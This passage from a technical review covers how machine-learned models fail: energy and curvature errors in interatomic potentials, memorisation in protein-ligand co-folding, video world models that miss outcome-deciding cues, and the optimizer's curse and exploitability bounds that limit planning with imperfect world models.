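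The original model's energy error on separate test arrangements was 21 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an eV). Fine-tuning on 10 examples from its own simulations reduced this to 10.3, and using 50 examples reduced it only to 10.2. With repeated fine-tuning, 50 examples reduced it to 5.8. Force errors were nearly the same under both procedures, so checking forces alone would have missed the difference.

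The two corrected models then each simulated the liquid for eight nanoseconds. With the model trained only on the original's examples, hydrogen atoms left oxygen and bonded to chlorine, a reaction that should not have happened. The repeatedly fine-tuned model produced no such reactions. Wong and Yang ran only one long simulation with each model, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

Neither procedure removed the bias completely. In shorter simulations, the original model's energies averaged about 16 meV per atom below DFT's. Correction with the original model's examples reduced this gap to about 11 meV per atom, and repeated fine-tuning reduced it to about 5.

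### Errors that rescaling cannot fix

Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found that MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet often predict a ridge where DFT has a valley. Multiplying every energy by 1.12 makes the valleys steeper, but it can't turn these ridges into valleys, because the predicted curvature there is negative and a positive multiplier doesn't change its sign.

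Liu and colleagues compared the models along particular directions of atomic movement. When two of the three models predicted positive curvature and the third disagreed, DFT confirmed the majority's prediction in 55 of 57 cases. When the majority predicted negative curvature, DFT confirmed it in only 5 of 56. Even when all three predicted negative curvature, they were right in just 5 of 14 cases. A false ridge can also split one valley into two. Liu and colleagues took ten stable structures the models had predicted beside such ridges and used DFT to move the atoms downhill. Nine ended up in a valley that was already known.

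These errors still tend toward too little curvature, as softening would suggest. This is partly because Liu and colleagues tested the directions in which each model predicted the lowest curvature. But people searching for new materials select cases in much the same way when they follow up predicted instabilities. In a later test on 18 new structures, nine of twelve predicted instabilities were false. Liu and colleagues also tested a newer model, SevenNet-Omni, on three false instabilities, and it avoided all of them.

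Researchers can also predict where a potential's errors will be largest. Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, squeezed and stretched about 3,200 crystals by the same percentages. At 10%, all eleven potentials had larger typical force errors on the squeezed crystals, by an overall factor of 2.1 in one collection and 3.3 in another. Most of this gap arises because squeezed atoms push on each other harder, so the forces to be predicted are larger. Among crystals with similar true forces, the factor fell to between 0.99 and 1.20 in the first collection and between 1.11 and 1.47 in the second.

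### Predicting how drugs bind

Co-folding models, which predict how a drug attaches to a protein, have a different problem. They take the protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, called a ligand, and predict the position of every atom when the two are bound. They learn from structures that laboratories have measured. Unlike interatomic potentials, they don't calculate forces or follow the molecules as they come together.

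*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. All four models were less accurate on complexes whose protein pocket and ligand position were less similar to those in the closest training example. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that on 90 of the least familiar ligands, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 29% of the time and three other models between 16% and 28%.

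The models usually found the right pocket but placed the ligand incorrectly within it. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1, which made more of the test cases familiar, but it did not seem to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The models did better with ligands that occur in many different proteins, such as the helper molecules that enzymes use. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions.

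Other results complicate this conclusion. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared predictions with measured structures for a single viral protein, Mac1. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put 90–92% of the ligands in the right area, while a conventional docking program managed 80%. The three models could also accurately reproduce the positions of ligands unlike those in their training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined predictions of how strongly ligands bind, rather than where. Accuracy depended on how familiar the protein's family was, but the ligand's similarity to known ones made no significant difference. A record-keeper therefore needs to know which kind of familiarity matters for the task.

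A co-folding model can generate many possible positions for the same ligand, and disagreement among them is also a warning sign, one that can be checked without access to the training data. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) found, using sets of 25 positions, that agreement among them indicates accuracy.

All this helps predict where a co-folding model will fail, but not how it will misplace the ligand. If the models memorise, their errors might shift the ligand toward the position of a similar one in the training data. The similarity scores in Runs N' Poses can't show whether this happens because, as *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) points out, they describe the measured position of each ligand, not the positions the models generated.

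Changing the protein is a better test of whether the direction of the error can be predicted. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* describes a test on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The test replaced every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the positive charges that hold the negatively charged ATP in place. AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still put ATP in the same pocket in much the same way. These models have to put ATP somewhere, so a predicted position is not by itself a prediction that ATP binds. But someone who suspected memorisation could have guessed that the models would repeat the familiar position.

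*Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* reports a similar insensitivity when AlphaFold 3's own error estimate was used to pick out molecules that bind to particular kinases, a large family of proteins that includes CDK2. The estimate helped separate binders from decoys but showed no apparent relation to binding strength. It also often favoured molecules meant for a different kinase if the two proteins had a cysteine, the amino acid to which these drugs attach, in a similar position. Some of those molecules may bind to both kinases, but the study concludes that AlphaFold 3 is not yet suitable for predicting which of several related proteins a drug will bind.

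## Video world models that look right but get the physics wrong

When someone changes the one detail that determines what happens next, video world models still predict the same future. The co-folding models that kept putting ATP in its usual pocket made a similar mistake. In video, the mistake is easy to miss because the wrong prediction can still look real.

A video is plausible if it could be a recording of something that happened. Tracking the physical state is harder, because the model has to distinguish between states that lead to different outcomes and predict the right outcome for each. A box near a table edge tips over if its centre of mass lies beyond the edge, and otherwise it stays put. Clips of the box falling and of it staying still both look plausible, but only one is right for any given first frame.

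### Small cues and average losses

Learning where the tipping point is does little to reduce a model's training loss. Suppose one clip in a thousand shows an object so close to an edge that a few millimetres decide whether it falls. A model that always predicts a fall gets about half of these clips wrong, or one clip in 2,000 overall. Getting the colour of every tabletop slightly wrong might increase the loss more.

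Averaging error over the whole picture also hides mistakes. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate video model for each of eight simulated tasks to predict the results of actions. In a task where a pole pushes a rope, the squared error over the whole picture rose by about half when the rope's length differed from those in training, but the error over only the pixels that should have changed rose nearly fivefold. The models trained on compressed video instead of raw pixels, but their loss gave no extra weight to the parts that move.

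Some developers instead train models to predict learned visual features. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) argues that these models tend to ignore surface detail and focus on how things move. According to *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), they respond differently to possible and impossible events, while models that predict pixels are closer to chance at telling the two apart. But if the features are the same for a box just inside the edge and a box just past it, this kind of loss can't teach the model the difference either.

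### The Flip Test

In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of nearly identical first frames that lead to different outcomes. Half the pairs come from ten tasks in a physics simulator and half from 15 everyday tasks, though most of these everyday "real" frames are edited photographs or synthetic stills. In one simulated pair, a 20-centimetre cube has its centre of mass 2.9 centimetres inside the edge of a desk in one frame and 2.9 centimetres past it in the other.

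Each of 11 video models received a frame and a neutral description of the possible outcomes, and generated one video. Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video in text, then labeled the outcome the video showed. A video model passed a pair only if both vision-language models labeled each of its two videos as showing the right outcome.

Tossing a coin for each frame would pass 25% of the pairs. On real scenes, only two models did better, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 with 31.3% and MiniMax-H3 with 25.3%. On simulated scenes, no model passed more than 5.3%, and none passed any of the box pairs.

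Scores this far below chance are possible because the models aren't tossing a fair coin. If a model shows a fall with probability $p$ whatever the frame, it passes a pair with probability

$$p(1-p)$$

This is 25% when $p$ is one half, 9% when $p$ is 0.9, and zero when the model always shows a fall. Adding up the results that Luo and colleagues give for each model shows how often this happened:

| Result for a pair, all 11 models | Simulated | Real |
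|---|---|---|
| Both futures correct | 60 | 307 |
| Same future for both frames | 857 | 912 |
| Different futures, but not the right ones | 42 | 55 |
| Unclear video, or judges disagreed | 691 | 376 |

The models predicted the same future for both frames in 89% of the simulated pairs with a clear result and 72% of the real ones. The strict scoring, which counts an unclear video as wrong, also lowers the results, but not enough to explain why they are so low. With only the stricter of the two judges, Gemini Omni Flash would have passed 34.7% of the real pairs.

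A model that couldn't detect the overhang but generated falls and non-falls equally often would pass about a quarter of the pairs. So these models miss the cue and also favor one outcome too strongly. That bias may still be a sensible guess for their training videos, where the two outcomes may not be equally common.

The table shows a smaller problem with real scenes than the headline scores do. When the models predicted different futures for a real pair, they got both right in 307 of 362 cases, compared with 60 of 102 for simulated pairs, which is not much better than chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain familiar signs of the outcome, such as a cup visibly hanging over an edge, while in a simulated pair only the deciding quantity changes.

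Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models were reacting to the edge or to any change in the picture. They placed objects at four equally spaced positions, so that only the middle of the three steps between positions crossed the tipping point. The share of predictions that changed on the middle step differed from the share on the outer steps by at most seven percentage points, and the difference was not distinguishable from zero for any model.

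The first frame does contain enough information to predict the outcome. The vision-language model Gemini 4 Argon passed 87.3% of the real pairs when it answered in text and 93.3% when it could write code to measure the image. Giving it a physics engine as well changed the prediction in only 4 of 761 runs, so the difficulty was in measuring the scene rather than working out what would follow.

Luo and colleagues then put the correct outcome in the video models' prompts. Gemini Omni Flash's average score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, which means it can often generate the correct outcome when told what it is, but doesn't predict it on its own. It still failed 39% of the simulated pairs. These experiments don't show whether the encoder loses the overhang during compression or a later part of the network fails to use it.

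### Changing the description instead of the picture

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 319 pairs of prompts that explicitly state the condition that determines the outcome. Both prompts in a pair start from the same frame of driving or robot-arm footage but differ in one condition, such as whether a car accelerates gently or hard. The main score averages four checks on each pair: whether the actions differ as described, the motions diverge in a physically sensible way, the backgrounds match, and the right difference appears at the end.

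The best model, Grok Imagine, scored 51.7%, and the four open-source models averaged about 28%. HunyuanVideo-1.5 had one of the largest gaps between single videos and pairs. When judged alone, 64.4% of its videos passed the physics check, but only 12.2% of its pairs did. Part of that gap comes from counting in pairs, since two independent videos with that pass rate would both pass only about 41% of the time. The rest suggests that changing the condition often didn't have the right effect.

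In 314 cases, both videos passed every individual check. Of these pairs, 13.1% still failed the physics comparison and 8.3% failed the outcome comparison. In most failed pairs, however, at least one video also had a fault of its own. Failures that appear only in the comparison may matter most for planning, because a planner that compares gentle and hard braking would receive two convincing futures that don't differ.

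The models' end states differed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force of an action, but only 14.2% of those that changed surface friction and 7.4% of those that changed an object's mass. Cai and colleagues think the models respond best to conditions with striking visual effects, and point out that a light cup and a heavy block can look alike in the first frame.

*PhysicsLENS* (2026) provides weak support for this. All four models tested produced slightly less plausible videos when given a description of a property that the frame didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot, but the drop was not statistically significant. But visibility can't be the whole explanation. In What-If World, the models did about as badly when only the timing of an action changed as they did on friction.

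### Copying the nearest training case

An earlier experiment shows more clearly what a video model may do instead of tracking the state. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Each video shows a ball moving at a steady speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling under gravity. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed.

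For a steadily moving ball within the training range, the best-trained large model had a speed error of 0.012. This is nearly perfect, since measuring speeds from the true videos already gives an error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427. Increasing the data from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the model from 22 million to 310 million parameters did not fix the out-of-range error.

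More data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made videos that each used four objects from a set of eight, and kept ten of the 70 possible combinations out of training. As the training data grew, the share of physically abnormal videos for those ten combinations fell from 67% to 10%.

The models' errors outside the training data could often be traced back to that data. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models copy the closest training example, and that colour matters most in determining which is closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. Someone who knew this order and the training videos could have predicted that the red square would change shape and keep its colour.

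Later results partly support the finding about scale. In the Flip Test, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super averaged 13.7%, compared with 10.7% for the smaller Cosmos3-Nano and 10.3% for the older Cosmos-Predict2.5. In What-If World, however, the commercial models averaged 43.1%, well above the open-source ones, a difference that could be due to size, data or something else.

Xue and colleagues' results also show that unfamiliar conditions don't always cause a large error. The table gives the squared error on moving pixels, in thousandths.

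| Task | What was new in the test | Error in familiar conditions | Error in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Number and position of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stacking cubes | Position of the target | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pouring water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Moving a two-link arm | Goal region | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pushing sand | Amount of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pushing a rope | Length of the rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
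| Moving a cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Moving a seven-joint arm | Goal area | 13.5 | 53.8 |

The error for pushed cubes even fell, possibly because some of the new scenes contain a single cube. Xue and colleagues conclude that the models perform well on tasks with few moving parts and clear geometry, and badly on tasks with many joints or materials that bend. So the size of an error depends on how complicated the new motion is, as well as on whether it falls outside the training range.

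### Physics inside the network

Kang and colleagues treated a model's internal knowledge as inaccessible and judged it only by the model's predictions. Other researchers have since examined models' internals and found more knowledge of physics than the videos suggest.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier or formula applied to a model's internal activity. Joseph and colleagues used probes to detect impossible events from the activity inside video encoders. They could also read a ball's speed from the earliest layers and its direction from about a third of the way through. When they blocked attention between nearby moments at that depth, accuracy at detecting impossible events fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, close to chance. Accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

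Encoders analyse videos but don't generate them. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied generators in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* by running the generation process backward from finished clips to recover the network's internal states. Probes on these states in one model, WAN-1.3B, distinguished possible from impossible clips about 81% of the time. Probes on the compressed video that the network receives were right only 50% of the time, which is chance. On films of falling balls from Kang and colleagues' dataset, probes could also read the initial velocity almost perfectly in two of the three models and fairly well in the third.

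Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, located this information more precisely. They added noise to simulated videos, fed them to three generators, and probed the generators for quantities such as speed, momentum and gravity. Probes that read only the 1–2% of tokens around the moving object worked better than probes that read all of them. Probes could detect speed in the generators even when the noise was so strong that a probe on the input found nothing.

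Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Suppose the garden program stores the ball's speed in one number and its position in another, but draws the next frame from the position alone. A probe will read the speed perfectly, yet changing the stored speed won't move the ball on the screen. To find out whether a model uses a quantity, researchers can alter it inside the network and see whether the video changes.

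Kneifl and colleagues did this for the direction in which a ball rolls, and the change could reverse the ball's motion in the generated video, so the model clearly uses that information. Esmati and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time and found that the layers where physics was easiest to read were not the ones that most affected the generated video. How well a probe works is therefore a poor guide to how much the output depends on the information the probe reads.

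Some evidence suggests that video models don't use all the information they contain. *Proprio* (2026) paired real videos with a generator's own physically wrong versions and scored both by how well they fitted the generator's internal predictions. The real video scored better in 82.2% of pairs. This may be partly because the real videos had more natural textures or lighting, but it suggests that the generator could have detected many of its own mistakes.

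*Apple-π* (2026) tested 11 models on mechanics problems with the masses, speeds and angles written on the first frame. The video model VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.92 out of 1 for copying those numbers, but only 0.20 for producing the motion they imply.

These findings are compatible with the Flip Test results because the tasks differ. In both probing studies of generators, the network received the whole clip, either clean or covered in noise, and a ball's speed can be recovered from a whole clip. In the Flip Test, the model must predict what follows from the first frame alone. Neither probing study checked whether a model that had just failed a Flip Test pair represented the box's overhang internally. Such a test could show whether the model loses the cue while encoding the frame or retains it without using it in the prediction.

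### Errors that many models share

The most widespread error is predicting the same future for two different situations. This was the most common result in the Flip Test for all 11 models on real scenes and for nine of them on simulated scenes. Models also share a problem with object persistence, but the direction of the error varies. In Xue and colleagues' tests, cubes and some of the water occasionally vanished, while in the Flip Test objects sometimes multiplied.

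The models may also share a bias toward predicting that an event happens. Luo and colleagues describe every model's predictions for a few example pairs, five of which test whether an object falls, collapses or passes through a gap. Across these five pairs, the models predicted the same future for both frames 38 times, and in 30 of those cases the event happened in both videos. For a book near the edge of a desk, seven models predicted a fall both times and two predicted that it would stay put both times. Someone who knew the training data might have expected this, since people are more likely to film and share a fall than a book lying still. But five pairs are too few to establish a shared bias, and for a stack of books that loses its prop, the models split four to three.

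Someone tracking a single model's outputs could make a firmer prediction. Luo and colleagues gradually moved objects from clearly safe positions to clearly unsafe ones, and each of the three video models they tested this way kept roughly the same bias on a given task as the positions changed. If one of these models showed a dozen boxes falling, an observer could predict that its errors would mainly involve boxes that should stay put.

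## Why choosing the best predicted plan selects for model error

When a planner uses a world model to choose, from many plans, the one with the highest predicted value, that prediction is probably too high. This error is predictable without knowing anything about the model's training data or past mistakes. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when no individual prediction is biased.

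Suppose the garden robot can choose between ten routes to the ball, each with a true return of 6.2. The model's prediction for each route is off by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten predictions averages about 7.7. The planner picks the route with that prediction, but the robot still earns 6.2. The prediction for the chosen route is therefore about 1.5 too high on average, even though the model doesn't tend to overrate routes in general.

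The gap grows to about 2.5 with 100 routes and 3.2 with 1,000. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a simple approximation for the average of the largest of $n$ such errors:

$$(0.2069\,\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$$

The cross-entropy method described earlier keeps the best ten of 300 plans in each round. If all 300 were equally good, the model's predictions for the ten plans kept in the first round would be too high by an average of about 2.2 standard deviations. This calculation doesn't apply to later rounds, because the planner then draws plans that resemble the ones it kept.

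Someone who knows only the number of plans and the typical size of the errors can therefore predict the direction and rough size of the error in the winning plan's prediction, without knowing which plan will win or what the model got wrong about it.

### What the size of the gap depends on

The direction of the error needs few assumptions. The winning prediction is at least as high as the prediction for whichever plan is truly best. If the predictions are unbiased, the one for the best plan is right on average. So the winning prediction averages at least the true value of the best plan, and no plan can deliver more than that. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes this as

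$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$$

where $X_a$ is the prediction for option $a$. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same optimism for decisions that people optimise on a sample of data, and relates it to overfitting.

The figures of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 depend on the further assumptions that the plans are equally good and that the errors are unbiased, independent, normal and equally spread. This table shows the effect of changing one assumption about the errors at a time while keeping their standard deviation at 1.

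| Plans compared | Independent normal errors | Normal errors, correlation 0.75 | Independent uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.73 |

Correlated errors shrink the gap. If the model leaves out a headwind, it may overrate every route, and an error common to all the routes doesn't affect which one is chosen. If the errors of every pair of routes have a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the error variance is specific to individual routes, which halves the gap. The gap also shrinks when groups of routes share errors. If 1,000 routes are slight variations on ten basic ones, and each variation has the same error as its basic route, the gap is about 1.5, the same as for ten routes.

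The distribution of the model's errors matters most in large searches. Uniformly distributed errors have a firm upper limit, so comparing 1,000 plans instead of 100 hardly widens the gap between the chosen plan's predicted and actual value. The gap widens much more when errors are usually small but occasionally enormous.

A general bias can cause the best-looking route to be underrated instead of overrated. If the bias lowers every route's rating by 2, the best-looking of ten is still underrated by about 0.5, but the best-looking of 1,000 is overrated by 1.2.

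Independence isn't necessary for the effect to exist. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered $m$ equally good actions whose errors add up to exactly zero and have a mean square of $C$. However the errors depend on each other, the highest estimate is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With ten actions and $C = 1$, this minimum is one third, which occurs when nine estimates are a third too high and the tenth is 3 too low. The minimum falls as the number of actions grows, but only because such lopsided errors become possible. If the errors are independent, the overestimate instead rises with the number of actions.

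### When the overrated plan is also the wrong one

The robot in the example lost nothing by following its planner, since all the routes were equally good. In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is a reason to distrust the predicted value of a decision, but that the decision itself may still be the best available.

Suppose instead that the routes' true values vary as much as the errors do, both with a standard deviation of 1. The route with the highest predicted value out of ten is then predicted to be about 2.2 above average, but its true value is only about 1.1 above average. With 1,000 routes, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Searching 1,000 routes instead of ten therefore roughly doubles both the real gain over an average route and the amount by which the prediction overstates it.

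The curse weakens when the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equally good, the chosen option's true value fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. In a 2007 correction, they report that this shortfall dropped to 0.54 when the true values were 1 apart and 0.21 when they were 2 apart, and that the best option was chosen 73% and 92% of the time. The original paper had reported shortfalls of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse weakens more slowly than they first thought. Consistent with this, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that leaving the winning option's estimated value uncorrected works best when the options differ a lot, and that correcting it helps when they are similar.

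An ideal forecaster would avoid the optimizer's curse. Her forecast for each plan is its expected value given everything she knows, and her choice depends only on what she knows, so she learns nothing new by choosing. In the example with equal variances, she would halve each raw score's distance from the average. She would still choose the plan with the highest raw score, but her forecast of its value would be correct on average. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind.

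Training a world model on squared error also pushes its predictions toward the conditional mean, but only for the mix of situations in its training data. A planner changes that mix because it may generate thousands of action sequences that nobody has tried and keep the few with the highest scores. Training doesn't force the errors on those few to average to zero.

The adjustment can also change which plan ranks highest, if the model is more reliable about some plans than others. Suppose true values again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One plan crosses familiar lawn, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores 1.5. Another goes behind the shed, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2, and scores 2.5. The best estimate of the first plan's true value is 0.8 times its score, or 1.2, and the best estimate of the second's is 0.2 times its score,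 or 0.5. A planner that compares raw scores would choose the plan that goes behind the shed, even though the lawn plan has the higher estimated value.

Unreliable predictions are more spread out, so most of the very high scores come from them. A planner that ignores differences in reliability will tend to favour plans outside the model's training regime, where the model's errors are usually largest.

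*Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the error comes from having many options instead. One action ends the task with a reward of 0. Another leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards vary randomly around an average of −0.1, so going there is a mistake. But if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a learning program has tried each of ten such actions once, the best of them will appear to earn about 1.4.

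In many learning methods, an overestimate at one state then spreads to the states that lead to it. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested for overestimates in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action directly, without a world model. Its estimates ended up consistently higher than the returns it earned, and far higher in some games. Using one set of weights to choose an action and another to evaluate it reduced the overestimates and raised the scores in several games. This suggests that the overestimates had been harming DQN's choices, which wouldn't have happened if they had been the same for every action.

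Searching more plans with the same model can also make the real result worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand routes the robot through a fence that the model leaves out, and the model predicts a higher return for these adversarial plans than for any workable one. The planner will then pick an adversarial plan whenever its search includes one. The chance of that is 1% if it draws ten plans at random, 63% if it draws 1,000, and 99% if it draws 4,500.

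### Two policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exact definition of model exploitation, adapted from an earlier definition of reward hacking. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in reality and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

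$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi)$$

The model's predicted returns put the two policies in the opposite order from their true returns. A model that doubled every return would be badly wrong but not exploitable, because it would still rank every pair of policies correctly.

The paper's main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to it. One example is the set of all policies that choose actions with adjustable probabilities. A wrong model is exploitable on any such set unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or unless either the predicted return or the real return is the same for every policy. A model that predicted the same future whatever the robot did would be unexploitable under the last exception, but it would be useless for planning.

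An example shows why a reversed pair must exist. Suppose two numbers describe the robot's policy, the probability that it goes after a ball on the lawn and the probability that it goes after one in the flower bed. Near the current policy, raising the lawn probability by one percentage point adds 3 to the real return, and raising the flower bed probability by one point adds 1. The model correctly predicts 3 for the lawn, but it predicts 2 for the flower bed because it leaves out the mud there.

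These rates form the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest improvement. The real gradient is (3, 1) and the model's is (3, 2). Lowering the lawn probability by one percentage point and raising the flower-bed probability by two changes the real return by −3 + 2 = −1 and the predicted return by −3 + 4 = +1, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

A reversed pair also exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions, because some small change to the plan then raises its predicted value and lowers its real value. If the gradients are exactly opposite, any small change that raises the predicted value lowers the real one. Avoiding reversed pairs therefore requires the gradients to point the same way wherever neither is zero.

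Most of the proof deals with that case. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so its behaviour in any small open region determines its behaviour everywhere. So if the gradients agree throughout even one such region, they agree across the whole space of policies, and the model and reality must rank all policies identically.

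The theorem still holds when the search is restricted to the policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small, or to the policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny. The paper gives a three-state example in which the return can't exceed 10. One wrong model reverses two policies by about 0.3, which a designer might reasonably ignore, and another reverses two by about 2.

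An optimiser also does not necessarily choose the worse policy of a reversed pair. In the garden example, a learning procedure that follows the model's gradient raises the lawn and flower-bed probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2. Each increase of three percentage points on the lawn and two in the flower bed raises the real return by 9 + 2 = 11. The direction is slightly wrong but still uphill, as it would be for any two gradients less than 90 degrees apart.

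Constraints can change that. Suppose a trip across the lawn takes twice as long as a trip to the flower bed, and the robot has no time to spare. To go to the flower bed more often, it has to give up lawn trips, each of which frees enough time for two flower bed trips. The model predicts a gain from this trade, so the planner makes it, and the real return falls.

Finite sets of policies are harder to analyse. A planner that compares 300 fixed candidates isn't searching an open set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model ranks at least two of them in the wrong order. In the paper's three-policy example, one policy always earns the reward, one never does and one sometimes does, and every possible model ranks them correctly. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets allow a wrong model to be both informative and unexploitable.

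### How far ahead a planner can safely look

It is more useful to ask how large a reversal can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model ε-exploitable if two policies exist such that one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. To find out when this can happen, the paper uses Kearns and Singh's 2002 simulation lemma, which bounds how far a policy's return in a model can differ from its return in reality.

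The limit depends on the model's worst single-step error. For each state and action, compare the true probabilities of the next states with the model's, add up the differences and halve the total. The largest result over all states and actions is

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\big|$$

where $T$ gives the true probabilities and $\hat{T}$ the model's. If a ball that hits the stone really goes left half the time, and the model puts the chance at 60%, the error there is 0.1.

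If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's reward function is exact, the original lemma bounds the error in any policy's predicted return by $\delta h(h-1)$, where $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $h = 200$, the bound is 398, which exceeds 200, the most any policy can earn.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain what goes wrong. The usual proof adds up to 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so after 150 steps it has counted 150%. But a prediction that has already parted from reality can't part from it again. The share that still agrees after $t$ steps is at least $0.99^t$, which is about 22% after 150 steps. Using this share, Lobel and Parr proved that the error is at most

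$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

For a horizon of 200, this gives 133. They also built an example that reaches the limit exactly, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions.

The step from this limit to exploitation is short. Suppose the model and reality disagree about two policies by more than ε each way. The two gaps add up to more than 2ε. That total also equals the error on one policy plus the opposite error on the other, and each of these is at most $B$. So $B$ must exceed ε, and a model for which $B$ is no larger than ε can't be ε-exploitable. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for the horizon gives what the paper calls the safe horizon:

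$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

Here ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate and δ is the model's worst single-step error. If the effective horizon is no longer than $H$, no pair of policies can be reversed by more than ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ is 10 and the safe horizon is 1 + 10 = 11. With δ = 0.0001, the square root is 100 and the safe horizon is 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. The paper also gives a simpler and slightly stricter rule that keeps the horizon below the square root itself, which is 10 and 100 in these two cases.

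The square root makes long-range planning look harder than it may be, because it depends on a fixed tolerance. A tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the horizon that the same limit allows grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy, from about 12 for δ = 0.01 to about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001.

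A case from the paper's proof illustrates a reversal at the limit. The robot is beside a pond and earns 1 for every step it stays dry. In reality, circling the pond to the left is safe, while circling to the right carries a 1% chance of falling in at each step, after which the robot earns nothing. The model has the two directions the wrong way round. At a horizon of 11, going left is really worth 11 and going right 10, but the model swaps these values. At a horizon of 101, the real values are 101 and 50.5, so a planner that follows the model goes right and loses half the possible return.

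Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy according to the model earns at most $2B$ less than the truly best policy, because the model can underestimate the truly best policy's return by at most $B$ and overestimate the chosen policy's return by at most $B$. At a horizon of 11 with δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 11.

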